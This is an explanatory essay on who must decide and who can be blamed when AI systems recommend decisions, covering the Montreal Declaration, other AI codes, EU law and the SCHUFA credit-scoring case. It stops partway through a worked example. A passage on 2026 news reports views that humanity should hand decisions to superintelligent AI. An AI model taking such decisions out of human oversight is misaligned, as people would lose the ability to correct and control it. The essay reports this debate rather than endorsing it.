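# Human responsibility for decisions recommended by AI: who must decide, and who can be blamed

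## Recommendations, decisions and the kinds of responsibility

Banks, hospitals, courts and armies use AI systems to produce recommendations, such as a score, a diagnosis or a target, which a person may accept or reject before anything happens. Under many codes of AI ethics, a human must make the final decision in such cases, and only humans can be held responsible for the result. The fullest statement of this view is the responsibility principle of the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian code of 2018. Both parts of the view are ambiguous. "Decide" can refer to any of several steps between a computer's calculation and its effect on somebody's life. "Responsible" can mean that a person caused a harm, had the job of preventing it, owes an explanation, deserves blame or must pay compensation.

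In a hypothetical case, a scoring company (the developer) builds a model that turns a loan applicant's financial record into a number. A bank (the deployer) buys the scores and sets a rule that recommends refusal for any score below 620. A loan officer at the bank (the user) sees the score and the recommendation and can overrule it, so he is the final decision-maker. A fault in the scoring company's software gives 560 to an applicant whose record merits 690. The officer refuses her the loan, and she loses the house she had hoped to buy.

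Real lenders have received scores like this one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2025), found that a coding error had led Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, to send lenders inaccurate scores. The CFPB said Equifax had introduced "test code" into a live scoring server. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, said the flawed code dated from March 2022 and that hundreds of thousands of consumers had wrong scores.

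### From prediction to execution

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They point out that a model that scores an applicant raises different legal issues and risks from a system that rejects her and files the refusal.

| Stage | In the loan case | What a person can still change |
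|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model outputs 560 | The scoring company can test the software and correct the score |
| Recommendation | The bank's rule turns 560 into "refuse" | The bank can move the cut-off, or send odd cases for a second look |
| Decision | The officer refuses | The officer can read the file, query the score and approve the loan |
| Execution | The refusal enters the bank's records and the letter goes out | The bank can reverse the refusal, perhaps too late for the house |

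The officer can ask to see this applicant's payslips and help her, but only the scoring company, which knows nothing about her beyond her record, can repair the fault for every applicant at once. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore ask different questions at each stage: whether the prediction was accurate and fair, whether the recommendation rested on permissible grounds, whether the person who adopted it used any judgement and could actually have overruled it, and whether whoever carried out the decision had the authority to do so and can undo it.

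The difference between a recommendation and a decision can also be stated formally. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive a computed risk score, and a simplified version of the model fits the loan officer. X is what he can see of an application, and λ(X) is the decision he would make without a score. A fixed rule R turns the score Y into a recommended decision R(Y), here "refuse" for any Y below 620. If R(Y) and λ(X) differ, he can follow either one. If they are the same, he ends up with the recommended decision whether or not the score influenced him. A bank that measures deference by counting how often its officers agree with the system will therefore overestimate it. Its files also will not show whether a wrong score misled an officer or he would have refused the applicant anyway.

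Sometimes a computer's recommendation takes effect without human review, as when a spam filter removes a message. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts such fully automatic decisions with partly automatic ones, which people make with a computer's help. In practice the difference can be small, because a reviewer who lacks the time, context or skill to judge a case may simply approve whatever the computer recommends. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or follow the computer to limit their own share of the responsibility.

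### Five kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, in the sense that it was his job. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list of senses to AI systems.

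Causal responsibility means being a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. The faulty code, the bank's cut-off and the officer's deference all meet this test. If the officer had refused the applicant because of her file, before looking at the score, the faulty code would not have been a cause. Software can be a cause and can have a task, but Porter and colleagues deny it moral responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, and legal responsibility because no legal system treats it as a person.

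Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The scoring company should test its code before release, the bank should watch for improbable scores, and the officer should read the application. These duties can themselves be unfair. Porter and colleagues want them to be clear, suited to the setting, possible for the person to carry out, and compatible with the person's other duties. A bank gives its officer conflicting duties if it tells him to examine every file closely and also to finish sixty by five o'clock.

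A person is answerable for something when others may properly ask him to justify it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, prefer answerability to blame in engineering work, where people report faults more readily if they do not fear punishment. The applicant may ask the officer why he refused her. He might reply that her score was 560 and that nothing in the file made him doubt it. If that is a good reason, he has answered for the refusal and deserves no blame.

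To blame someone morally is to hold them at fault for a wrong they could have known about and avoided. The person must have not only caused harm but also fallen short of the care or respect they owed to others. Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay compensation or face punishment, and it does not always depend on fault.

A different person or organization can bear each of the five kinds of responsibility for a single refusal. Suppose an engineer at the scoring company asked for another week of tests and a manager said no. The engineer's code caused the wrong score. The bank had the job of noticing a batch of strange results. The officer owes the applicant an explanation because he refused her. The manager is to blame, and the scoring company pays. In the Equifax case, too, the company bore the penalty, regardless of which employees deserved blame. The CFPB found that Equifax had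 failed to maintain the reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy that American credit reporting law requires. The $15 million penalty also covered its mishandling of consumers' disputes.

### Forms of legal liability

Criminal liability normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Civil liability mostly concerns compensation and has several forms.

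Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Product liability, which is often strict, makes a manufacturer or seller liable for harm from a defective product. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for civil wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

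The applicant has no contract with the scoring company, and a contract normally gives rights only to those who made it. A negligence claim against the officer would depend partly on what a reasonable officer would do with a score of 560 and a healthy file. If the applicant won, the bank would normally be liable as his employer. The accuracy rule that Equifax broke also sets a standard of care. It requires reasonable procedures, so a wrong score does not by itself breach it.

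### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally to blame for an action only if he had enough control over it and knew enough about it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes both conditions and gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance excuses him unless it is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. Similarly, the loan officer has an excuse if he had no reason to doubt the 560, but not if the bank had circulated a warning about that week's scores and he had not bothered to open it.

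Philosophers disagree about how much awareness blame requires, and whether the officer is to blame depends on the answer. Some hold that a wrongdoer must have had the relevant belief consciously in mind when he acted. An officer who follows a wrong score almost never does, because he thinks the score is right. On this view, his ignorance counts against him only if he knowingly caused it, for example by deleting the warning while aware of what might follow. Few people do that, so most people who follow bad recommendations would escape blame. Opponents point to a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, and who seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy. The more common test is whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

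A reviewer's control over decisions can be just as doubtful. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer at a lending company who checks about 300 proposals a day from an automated agent, which leaves him 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He can reject any proposal, but he doesn't have time to examine them all properly. They conclude that the company remains accountable for what he approves, though they concede that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company and such a reviewer.

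Learning systems make both conditions harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites American judges who relied on risk scores without fully understanding how they were calculated, partly because the method was proprietary. Someone who cannot see how a score was produced will find it hard to foresee when it will be wrong. A system that keeps learning after release can also change its behaviour without anyone instructing it to.

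Responsibility is also hard to assign when a long chain of people contributes to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The encyclopedia's classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and any one of them alone might not have killed anyone. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learnt to ignore them.

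*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) distinguishes outcomes for which several people are responsible from outcomes for which nobody is. It counts a person as responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. If the fish in a river die only when two factories both pollute it, either factory could have saved them by not polluting, so both are responsible. The paper calls this diffusion. In another case, a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if a board and a governor both support it. When both oppose it, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so by this definition nobody is responsible for the execution. The same is true of a refused loan when a bank requires two signatures and both signatories decline. A responsibility gap, meaning a harm that seems to call for blame although no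 person meets the conditions for it, can thus arise without any computer. The result depends on the definition, however. Opposition from either the board or the governor was enough to deny clemency, and a definition based on that would make both responsible.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines produce such cases by their nature. He started from the ordinary rule for machines, which relies on a manual, written or merely understood, that describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. Responsibility goes to whoever had control. Occasionally nobody had control,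 as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle down a hole in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. Society then blames no one and accepts the loss.

This rule is hard to apply to systems that learn. The author of a conventional program writes every line and can find and fix any error, so he is responsible for the errors. A neural network stores what it has learnt in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while in use, tests are much less useful because the system keeps changing, and it has to make some errors in order to improve. Matthias imagined a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and causing a large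 financial loss. The manufacturer could perhaps prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In Matthias's view, statistics do not help either, because one lift can still make an error even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best.

So blaming the maker seems unjust. Blaming the operator seems no fairer, since the machine acts without his command and often with more speed or information than he has. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work. He concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, no human can justly be held responsible. He deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, so the conclusion covers liability as well as blame. He did allow that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning,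 but this would not make it responsible for stranding the executive.

On this argument, it matters a great deal what went wrong with the applicant's score. Stray test code is a defect of the old kind, and under the old rule the scoring company is responsible for it. Suppose instead that the model retrains itself every night and has learned a pattern from thousands of recent repayments that lowers the scores of people like her. The code all works as intended. The company did not foresee the pattern, the bank cannot see it, and the officer sees only her score of 560. But unlike anyone in the lift case, he has a chance to stop the harm before it happens.

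Matthias rejected that safeguard as a general answer. His example was a program that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. He called it the "trivial solution" to insist that a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He also thought it impossible, because the program was meant for places that had no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. If every machine could have an expert to control it, he argued, nobody would need the machine.

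## The Montreal Declaration's responsibility principle, clause by clause

Fourteen years after Matthias dismissed the human check as a trivial solution, the Montreal Declaration made it a general rule by calling for a human being to take the final decision wherever it would affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation. The Declaration also allows, as Matthias had, that a machine can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. Both positions appear in the responsibility principle, the ninth of its ten. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Declaration binds nobody but should guide standards, regulation and legislation (testimony available on openparliament.ca).

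### Drafting and consultation

Montréal Declaration Responsible AI (2018), the project that produced the declaration, describes its history in *2018 Report Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*. A committee of nine, most of them Montreal academics, wrote a preliminary version for a forum in November 2017, based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The committee kept it short and general so that the public could add detail. Between February and October 2018, more than 500 people took part in 15 workshops, where they discussed fictional near-future cases, such as a parole decision or a preventive arrest. Another 83 people answered an online survey, and the project received more than 15 written submissions. The University of Montreal unveiled the final text on 4 December 2018, according to *Official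 Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an announcement by Mila, the city's main AI research institute.

The draft principle on responsibility was a single sentence. It said that everyone with a stake in AI development should take responsibility by working to "counter the risks" of the technology, and it did not mention final decisions, killing, crime or blame. The Montreal AI Ethics Meetup, a discussion group, objected that the people responsible should also answer for the results. Several other submissions called for humans to be accountable for any legal decision a court or official reached with AI's help. Quebec's professional order of engineers asked for safeguards on engineers' accountability and warned of legal disputes over components from abroad.

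In the winter workshops, participants at 45 tables picked the issues they thought most urgent. Responsibility was a priority at 29 tables, autonomy at 26, privacy at 25 and democracy at 16. Concern was greatest in health care, where 10 of 12 tables chose responsibility. Its overall lead over autonomy was small, and the project sorted the answers under seven values its own committee had chosen. Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, who sent submissions, complained that the draft might have steered the whole debate and that the public should have helped to write it from the start.

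Most participants insisted that AI should remain a tool and that a human should make the final decision, whether on a court ruling, a job application or a diagnosis. The report's summary limits this demand to cases where "fundamental issues" are at stake. At the tables on justice and policing, participants feared that an algorithm would overlook people's ability to change. Participants at a table on education worried that teachers would defer to a computer's diagnosis of a pupil. One participant cared more about preventing the harm than about whom to sue.

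The survey respondents, many of whom already knew a lot about AI, dissented more. Many wanted humans to have the final say, but some pointed out that AI might become more accurate than people, less biased and harder to corrupt. One respondent thought that machines should make decisions that depend on speed, with a human still responsible for them. The draft's single sentence did not allow for this combination, but the final text does because it covers deciding and responsibility in separate clauses.

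### The wording in English and French

The English text is the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and the French is *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). Both introduce the five clauses with a general statement that AI must not lessen human responsibility when someone has to make a decision. The French word for this lessening is "déresponsabilisation", which can also mean that people stop feeling responsible. The English and French clauses also differ in several places.

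| Clause | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who can be responsible | "Only human beings", for decisions that stem from AI recommendations | The same |
| 2. Final decisions | A human "must" take them, "where time and circumstance permit" | A human should ("devrait") take them; no exception |
| 3. Killing | Humans must "always" decide | The same ("doit toujours") |
| 4. Offences | People who authorise an AI system to commit them, or negligently allow it to, are responsible | The same |
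| 5. Reliable systems | No blame if the system is "proven to be reliable" and was "used as intended" | No fault if it turns out to be reliable ("s'avère fiable") and its use was normal ("usage normal") |

The Montreal Declaration also explains how to read its ten principles together. None ranks above the others, readers must interpret them consistently, and one principle can set the limits of another. It adds that the principles, though ethical, can be interpreted legally. These instructions matter because several phrases in the responsibility principle are unclear on their own.

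### "Only human beings"

Taken literally, the opening clause would exclude companies such as banks, because they are not human beings. Only the individuals who worked at Equifax, and not the company itself, could be held responsible for its faulty scores. The drafters can hardly have intended this. Respondents to their survey most often named developers, companies and governments as responsible for the consequences of AI development. Elsewhere the Declaration gives businesses duties of their own, such as disclosing flaws in their systems that could be dangerous.

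The clause makes better sense as a rule against holding machines responsible. Workshop participants had worried that people would pass their responsibility to algorithms. The survey also asked whether Tay, a Microsoft chatbot known for its racist messages, could be blamed for them. Most respondents said no, on the grounds that it understood nothing, and blamed its designers instead.

The French text uses "êtres humains" (human beings) in the opening clause but "personnes" in the clauses on offences and reliable systems. A company is a "personne morale" in legal French, so those two clauses can cover companies more easily than the opening one can. Some philosophers hold that only individuals can deserve moral blame, and if they are right, the phrase "only human beings" is accurate for blame. It is inaccurate for liability either way, because courts and regulators often make companies pay.

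Another gap in the clause is that it covers only decisions that stem from recommendations. When a car brakes by itself, nobody has accepted a recommendation. A reader has to rely on the general statement about not lessening human responsibility to conclude that humans are also responsible for fully automatic decisions.

### Final decisions

The clause on final decisions applies wherever a decision affects "a person's life, quality of life, or reputation". Refusing someone a home loan clearly qualifies, and removing a spam message normally does not. Many cases fall in between, such as choosing the order in which a website shows job applicants to an employer.

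The English and French versions of the clause differ in strictness. In English a human "must" take the decision, but only "where time and circumstance permit". The French has no such exception, but uses the weaker verb "devrait" ("should"). Both versions therefore leave some room for automatic decisions. Other parts of the Declaration imply that such decisions will occur. Under its principle of democratic participation, decisions "made by AIS" (AI systems) that affect people's lives require a justification, and people should know when an AI system has made a decision about them.

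Time is the easier half of the English exception to interpret. A car's emergency brake has to act before the driver could read a warning, and the survey's respondents had suggested a similar limit for urgent decisions. "Circumstance" is much vaguer. It could cover Matthias's rural clinic without a pathologist, but also a bank that receives too many applications for its staff to read. Excusing the bank would defeat the rule, because any organisation could escape the duty by employing too few people. A narrower reading would excuse only limits that the deployer could not reasonably remove. The wording allows both readings, but the narrower one fits better with the aim of not lessening human responsibility.

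The decision should also be "free and informed". The phrase comes from the ethics of consent. The Declaration's privacy principle uses the same words for the consent a person must give before an AI system profiles her preferences to influence her. Workshop participants had taken free consent to mean that people are really able to refuse, and informed consent to mean that they receive and understand the relevant information.

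For the loan officer, freedom would mean being able to reject the recommendation without suffering for it at work. If the bank makes officers explain each departure from the score but never asks why they followed it, he is less free than the rules suggest. To be informed, he would need to know roughly what the score of 560 is based on. The Declaration requires systems that make such decisions to be intelligible to their creators. Users don't have to understand the model, but they should get a justification in language they understand that includes the most important factors behind the result. If he learns that two missed payments lowered the score, he can look for them in the file. It would also help him to know how often the scores are wrong, but the Declaration does not require a justification to include this.

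In the English text, a human "must" take the final decision, but that decision only "should" be free and informed. A reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day without examining them therefore meets the clause's requirement and fails only to follow its recommendation. Survey respondents described the same weakness in consent, which people routinely give to online agreements they have not read. Several legal systems have since had to define how much involvement counts as a human decision.

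### Killing and crime

The clause on killing has no exception for time or circumstance. This was probably deliberate, since the French text also distinguishes killing from other decisions, using "doit toujours" (must always) for killing and "devrait" (should) for the rest. The Declaration gives no reason, but two are obvious. A death can't be reversed, unlike a bank's refusal, which can be at least partly reversed. Armies also want autonomous weapons largely because they act faster than people, so an exception for lack of time would apply in just the cases that worry critics most.

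An overwhelming majority of survey respondents said that no one may use an autonomous weapon to kill, and the Declaration's final text matches their view. One respondent argued that whoever kills must be fully aware of what they are doing. Another asked why a human should have this privilege if a machine could decide better.

The clause concerns "the decision to kill", which is narrower than any decision that may lead to a death. A doctor who follows a mistaken recommendation, and whose patient then dies, has not decided to kill the patient, so the clause on final decisions applies instead, with its exception. The phrase is also oddly wide, because it is not limited to human victims. The survey had also asked about killing animals and about slaughterhouses run by AI, which most respondents opposed, and the Declaration's first principle concerns the well-being of all sentient beings. The text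 leaves open how specific the decision must be, for example whether a commander must choose each target or only the area and the hour. Diplomats negotiating over weapons have faced the same question.

Responsibility for killing "must not" pass to an AI system in the English version, and cannot ("ne peut") in the French. If a machine is unable to bear responsibility, there is no transfer to forbid. The English version therefore makes most sense as a ban on arrangements that let people act as though the machine were responsible, such as a chain of command in which every officer can say that the computer chose the target.

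Under the clause on offences, people are responsible if they authorise an AI system to commit a crime or negligently allow it to. Authorising a crime is a familiar basis for guilt. Negligence is more controversial, because the clause makes the careless person responsible for "this crime" itself, not merely for carelessness. This is quite plausible as a moral judgement, but as criminal law it would relax the usual requirement of a guilty mind. A company director who carelessly let a trading program defraud investors would be as responsible for the fraud as one who had ordered it. The word "commit" is also loose, since software has no state of mind that a court could find guilty.

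### Reliable systems and the absence of blame

Under the fifth clause, it is "not reasonable" to blame the people who developed or used an AI system for harm it has done, provided that the system was reliable and was used as intended. This is consistent with the opening clause. "Only human beings can be held responsible" means that anyone who is responsible must be human, not that some human is responsible for every harm. In the same way, a rule that only members may vote is compatible with an election in which nobody votes.

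The fifth clause fits less easily with the general aim of not lessening human responsibility. Suppose a bank's officers used to read every file and deserved blame for careless refusals. The bank then buys a reliable scoring system. There may be fewer wrong refusals, but the applicants who are wrongly refused no longer have anyone to blame. A defender of the clause could reply that harm without fault is nothing new. Doctors, for example, do not deserve blame for the rare side effects of a good drug they prescribe correctly.

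The clause also removes only one of the five kinds of responsibility. The officer still has to explain the refusal, and the scoring company still has to correct its model. The clause does not mention compensation. The French text is closer to the law on this point because it refers to attributing "la faute", and fault is the usual basis of civil liability in Quebec and France. A French-speaking lawyer could therefore read the clause as ruling out claims that depend on fault, but not claims based on strict liability.

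Whether a system's makers can be blamed depends largely on the word "reliable". The Declaration's glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent, "strictly superior to chance". If this were the whole test, the makers of a diagnostic program that was wrong for 49 patients in every 100 would escape blame. An overall success rate is also not very informative. If one patient in 100 has a certain disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every case.

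The Declaration's prudence principle sets a more sensible standard. Before an AI system goes on the market, it must meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" and pass tests that do not put people at risk. Public authorities and other stakeholders must have access to these tests. Since the Declaration is meant to be read consistently, a system should count as "proven to be reliable" only if it has met these requirements. The glossary's 51 per cent is then the minimum, and the required level depends on what the system does.

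However, one round of tests before release may not be enough. The principle of democratic participation requires people to be able to verify "at all times" that a system does what its makers programmed it to do, and to report any errors they find. The stray test code in the loan case would fail this standard, so the scoring company could not rely on the fifth clause. The model that retrains itself every night is a harder case. It may have passed every test before release, but nobody tested the version that produced the 560. Its makers could rely on the clause only if they had kept checking the model.

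The English and French versions also differ on proof and use. "Proven to be reliable" suggests that someone has to produce evidence, presumably the developer, who has the test results. "S'avère fiable" can mean only that the system turns out to be reliable, perhaps in an investigation after the harm. "Used as intended" naturally refers to the purpose and conditions the developer set, whereas "usage normal" could mean whatever users ordinarily do. If most drivers take their hands off the wheel although the manual forbids it, that use may be normal but not intended. The English wording would then deny protection to everyone involved, including a manufacturer whose only mistake was expecting drivers to obey the manual.

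It is also unclear whether the clause covers the final decision-maker. It applies to harm "inflicted by an AIS", but in the loan case the officer refused the application. If the clause covers him anyway, as a person involved in the system's use, it might excuse him for following a reliable score without thinking. That would conflict with the demand for an informed decision. The conflict disappears if the intended use includes the human check. A bank that bought the scores to aid its officers' judgement has not used them as intended if the officers don't exercise any judgement. Whether the excuse is justified even when the system is well tested and the user is careful is a separate dispute.

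### Other codes of ethics

The Declaration's general concerns were common at the time. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles, including the Montreal Declaration. Accountability was a theme in 97 per cent of them and human control of technology in 69 per cent, but a much smaller share called specifically for human review of automated decisions. The sets that covered accountability also differed widely on who is accountable and for what.

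UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by its member states in 2021, assigns responsibility more completely than the Montreal text. States should make sure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to natural persons or existing legal entities, at any stage of a system's life. This wording includes companies and covers automatic decisions as well as recommendations. Humans may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but not ultimate responsibility. As a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions. "As a rule" is weaker than Montreal's "always", but "life-and-death decisions" is broader than decisions to kill, since it would include choosing which patient gets the last ventilator.

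The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, are more permissive. They state that humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems, so a bank could comply by deciding once to automate its loan decisions, with no officer looking at any application. The principles call the designers and builders of advanced systems stakeholders in the moral implications of their use and misuse, but do not state who is to blame when something goes wrong.

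The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *AI Principles* in 2019. They make everyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle accountable for its proper functioning, according to their role, the context and the state of the art. In its *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022), the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society of computer scientists, instead holds organisations accountable for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Under this principle, the bank could not excuse itself by saying that the scoring model was opaque.

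None of these four codes has an equivalent of the fifth clause. The OECD's reference to the state of the art is the closest, because it could excuse a developer who had done everything that current methods allow, but it does not declare anyone free of blame. The UNESCO text conflicts with the clause if "ethical responsibility" includes blame, because a state that must always be able to attribute that responsibility cannot accept that some harms are nobody's fault. The two are compatible only if UNESCO's phrase means that somebody must always answer for the system and put things right.

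### The dispute of 2026 over ceding decisions

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. He thought many of the ethical principles were already known and that the world now needed institutions to apply them. His list resembles the Montreal clauses, but requiring human oversight is looser than requiring a human to make the decision. Someone who watches a system and can stop it is overseeing it, even if they never sign off on anything it does.

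In November, leaders of the largest AI companies argued about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in the Axios story *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand over such decisions and in many cases should. The story also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned against a loss of "agency and control".

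Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

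All three executives publicly oppose letting AI govern society, but Amodei distinguished government from particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), an article on the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, quotes him on AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish. He said his views on these uses were mixed, but he thought more independence for AI was "clearly desirable in many cases" because it would save many lives. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses in order to protect jobs and limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

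The Montreal Declaration's clause on final decisions instead depends on how a decision affects a person, regardless of whether the decision is made in government or in an everyday task. The use of an AI-designed drug can satisfy the clause if a human decides whether patients should receive it. A self-driving car is harder to reconcile with the clause because no passenger can approve every turn of the wheel. The English text permits such a car only if, on every journey and not just in an emergency, "time and circumstance" excuse the absence of a human decision.

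## Credit scoring and the law on what counts as a human decision

The Montreal Declaration calls for humans to make the final decision but does not define what that means. EU law has had to be more exact, because a company's legal duties can depend on whether a person or a computer made a decision. In the leading case, which concerned a refused loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even when they make the final decision.

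### The bar on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition, so a company can violate it even if no customer objects.

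A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

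Article 22 is more permissive than the Montreal Declaration in one respect. A bank that qualifies for an exception can let a computer refuse a loan and provide a human only if the applicant asks for one. By then, she may have lost the house she hoped to buy. A bank that does this without qualifying faces fines and compensation claims, whether or not anyone there deserves moral blame.

### The SCHUFA case

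SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, on the assumption that she will behave like other people with similar characteristics. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, called OQ in the judgment, whom a lender turned down after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

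SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. In October 2018, OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

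Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The CJEU found the effect significant enough because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit.

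Under this reasoning, it did not matter how carefully the lender's staff had considered OQ's application, because the relevant decision was SCHUFA's and no human had taken part in it. A loan officer who signed the refusal afterwards could not change that. Likewise, if the bank in the loan case almost always refuses people with scores like 560, the scoring company made a decision when its model produced that score.

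The CJEU was worried that companies would otherwise get round the law by dividing the work. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ, and the lender could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't have that information. The ruling closed this gap, but it did not settle whether OQ's score was wrong or whether anyone was to blame for it.

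The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, summarised the ruling as applying to a credit agency when lenders rely heavily on its scores. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023), the score need not lead automatically to a refusal, as long as it makes the person ineligible in practice. An agency could therefore sell the same score to two banks and come under Article 22 only because one of them follows it blindly, and it may have no way of knowing which one.

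The ruling did not ban credit scoring, since an agency can still use one of the exceptions. Consent is difficult to rely on for a company that most applicants never deal with, and the contract exception fits poorly because SCHUFA was not the one offering OQ a loan. The remaining exception is national law. Germany has a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU sent the case back for the Wiesbaden court to decide this point, as the law firm Michalsons noted.

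### When human review is meaningful

The CJEU did not have to say what a loan officer must do for his decision to count as human, but European data protection regulators had addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If he routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, his involvement does not count. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they indicate how regulators are likely to treat a bank.

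Three versions of the loan decision show how the test works. In each, the bank's cut-off is 620 and the applicant has a faulty score of 560.

In the first version, the clerk always accepts the score. Even if he has the authority to approve the loan and the bank records him as the person who decided, he has no influence on the result, so the refusal is solely automated. It is unlawful unless an exception applies. If one does and the applicant asks for human intervention, the guidelines also require the reviewer to be able to change the outcome, so the bank cannot send her back to a clerk who works in the same way.

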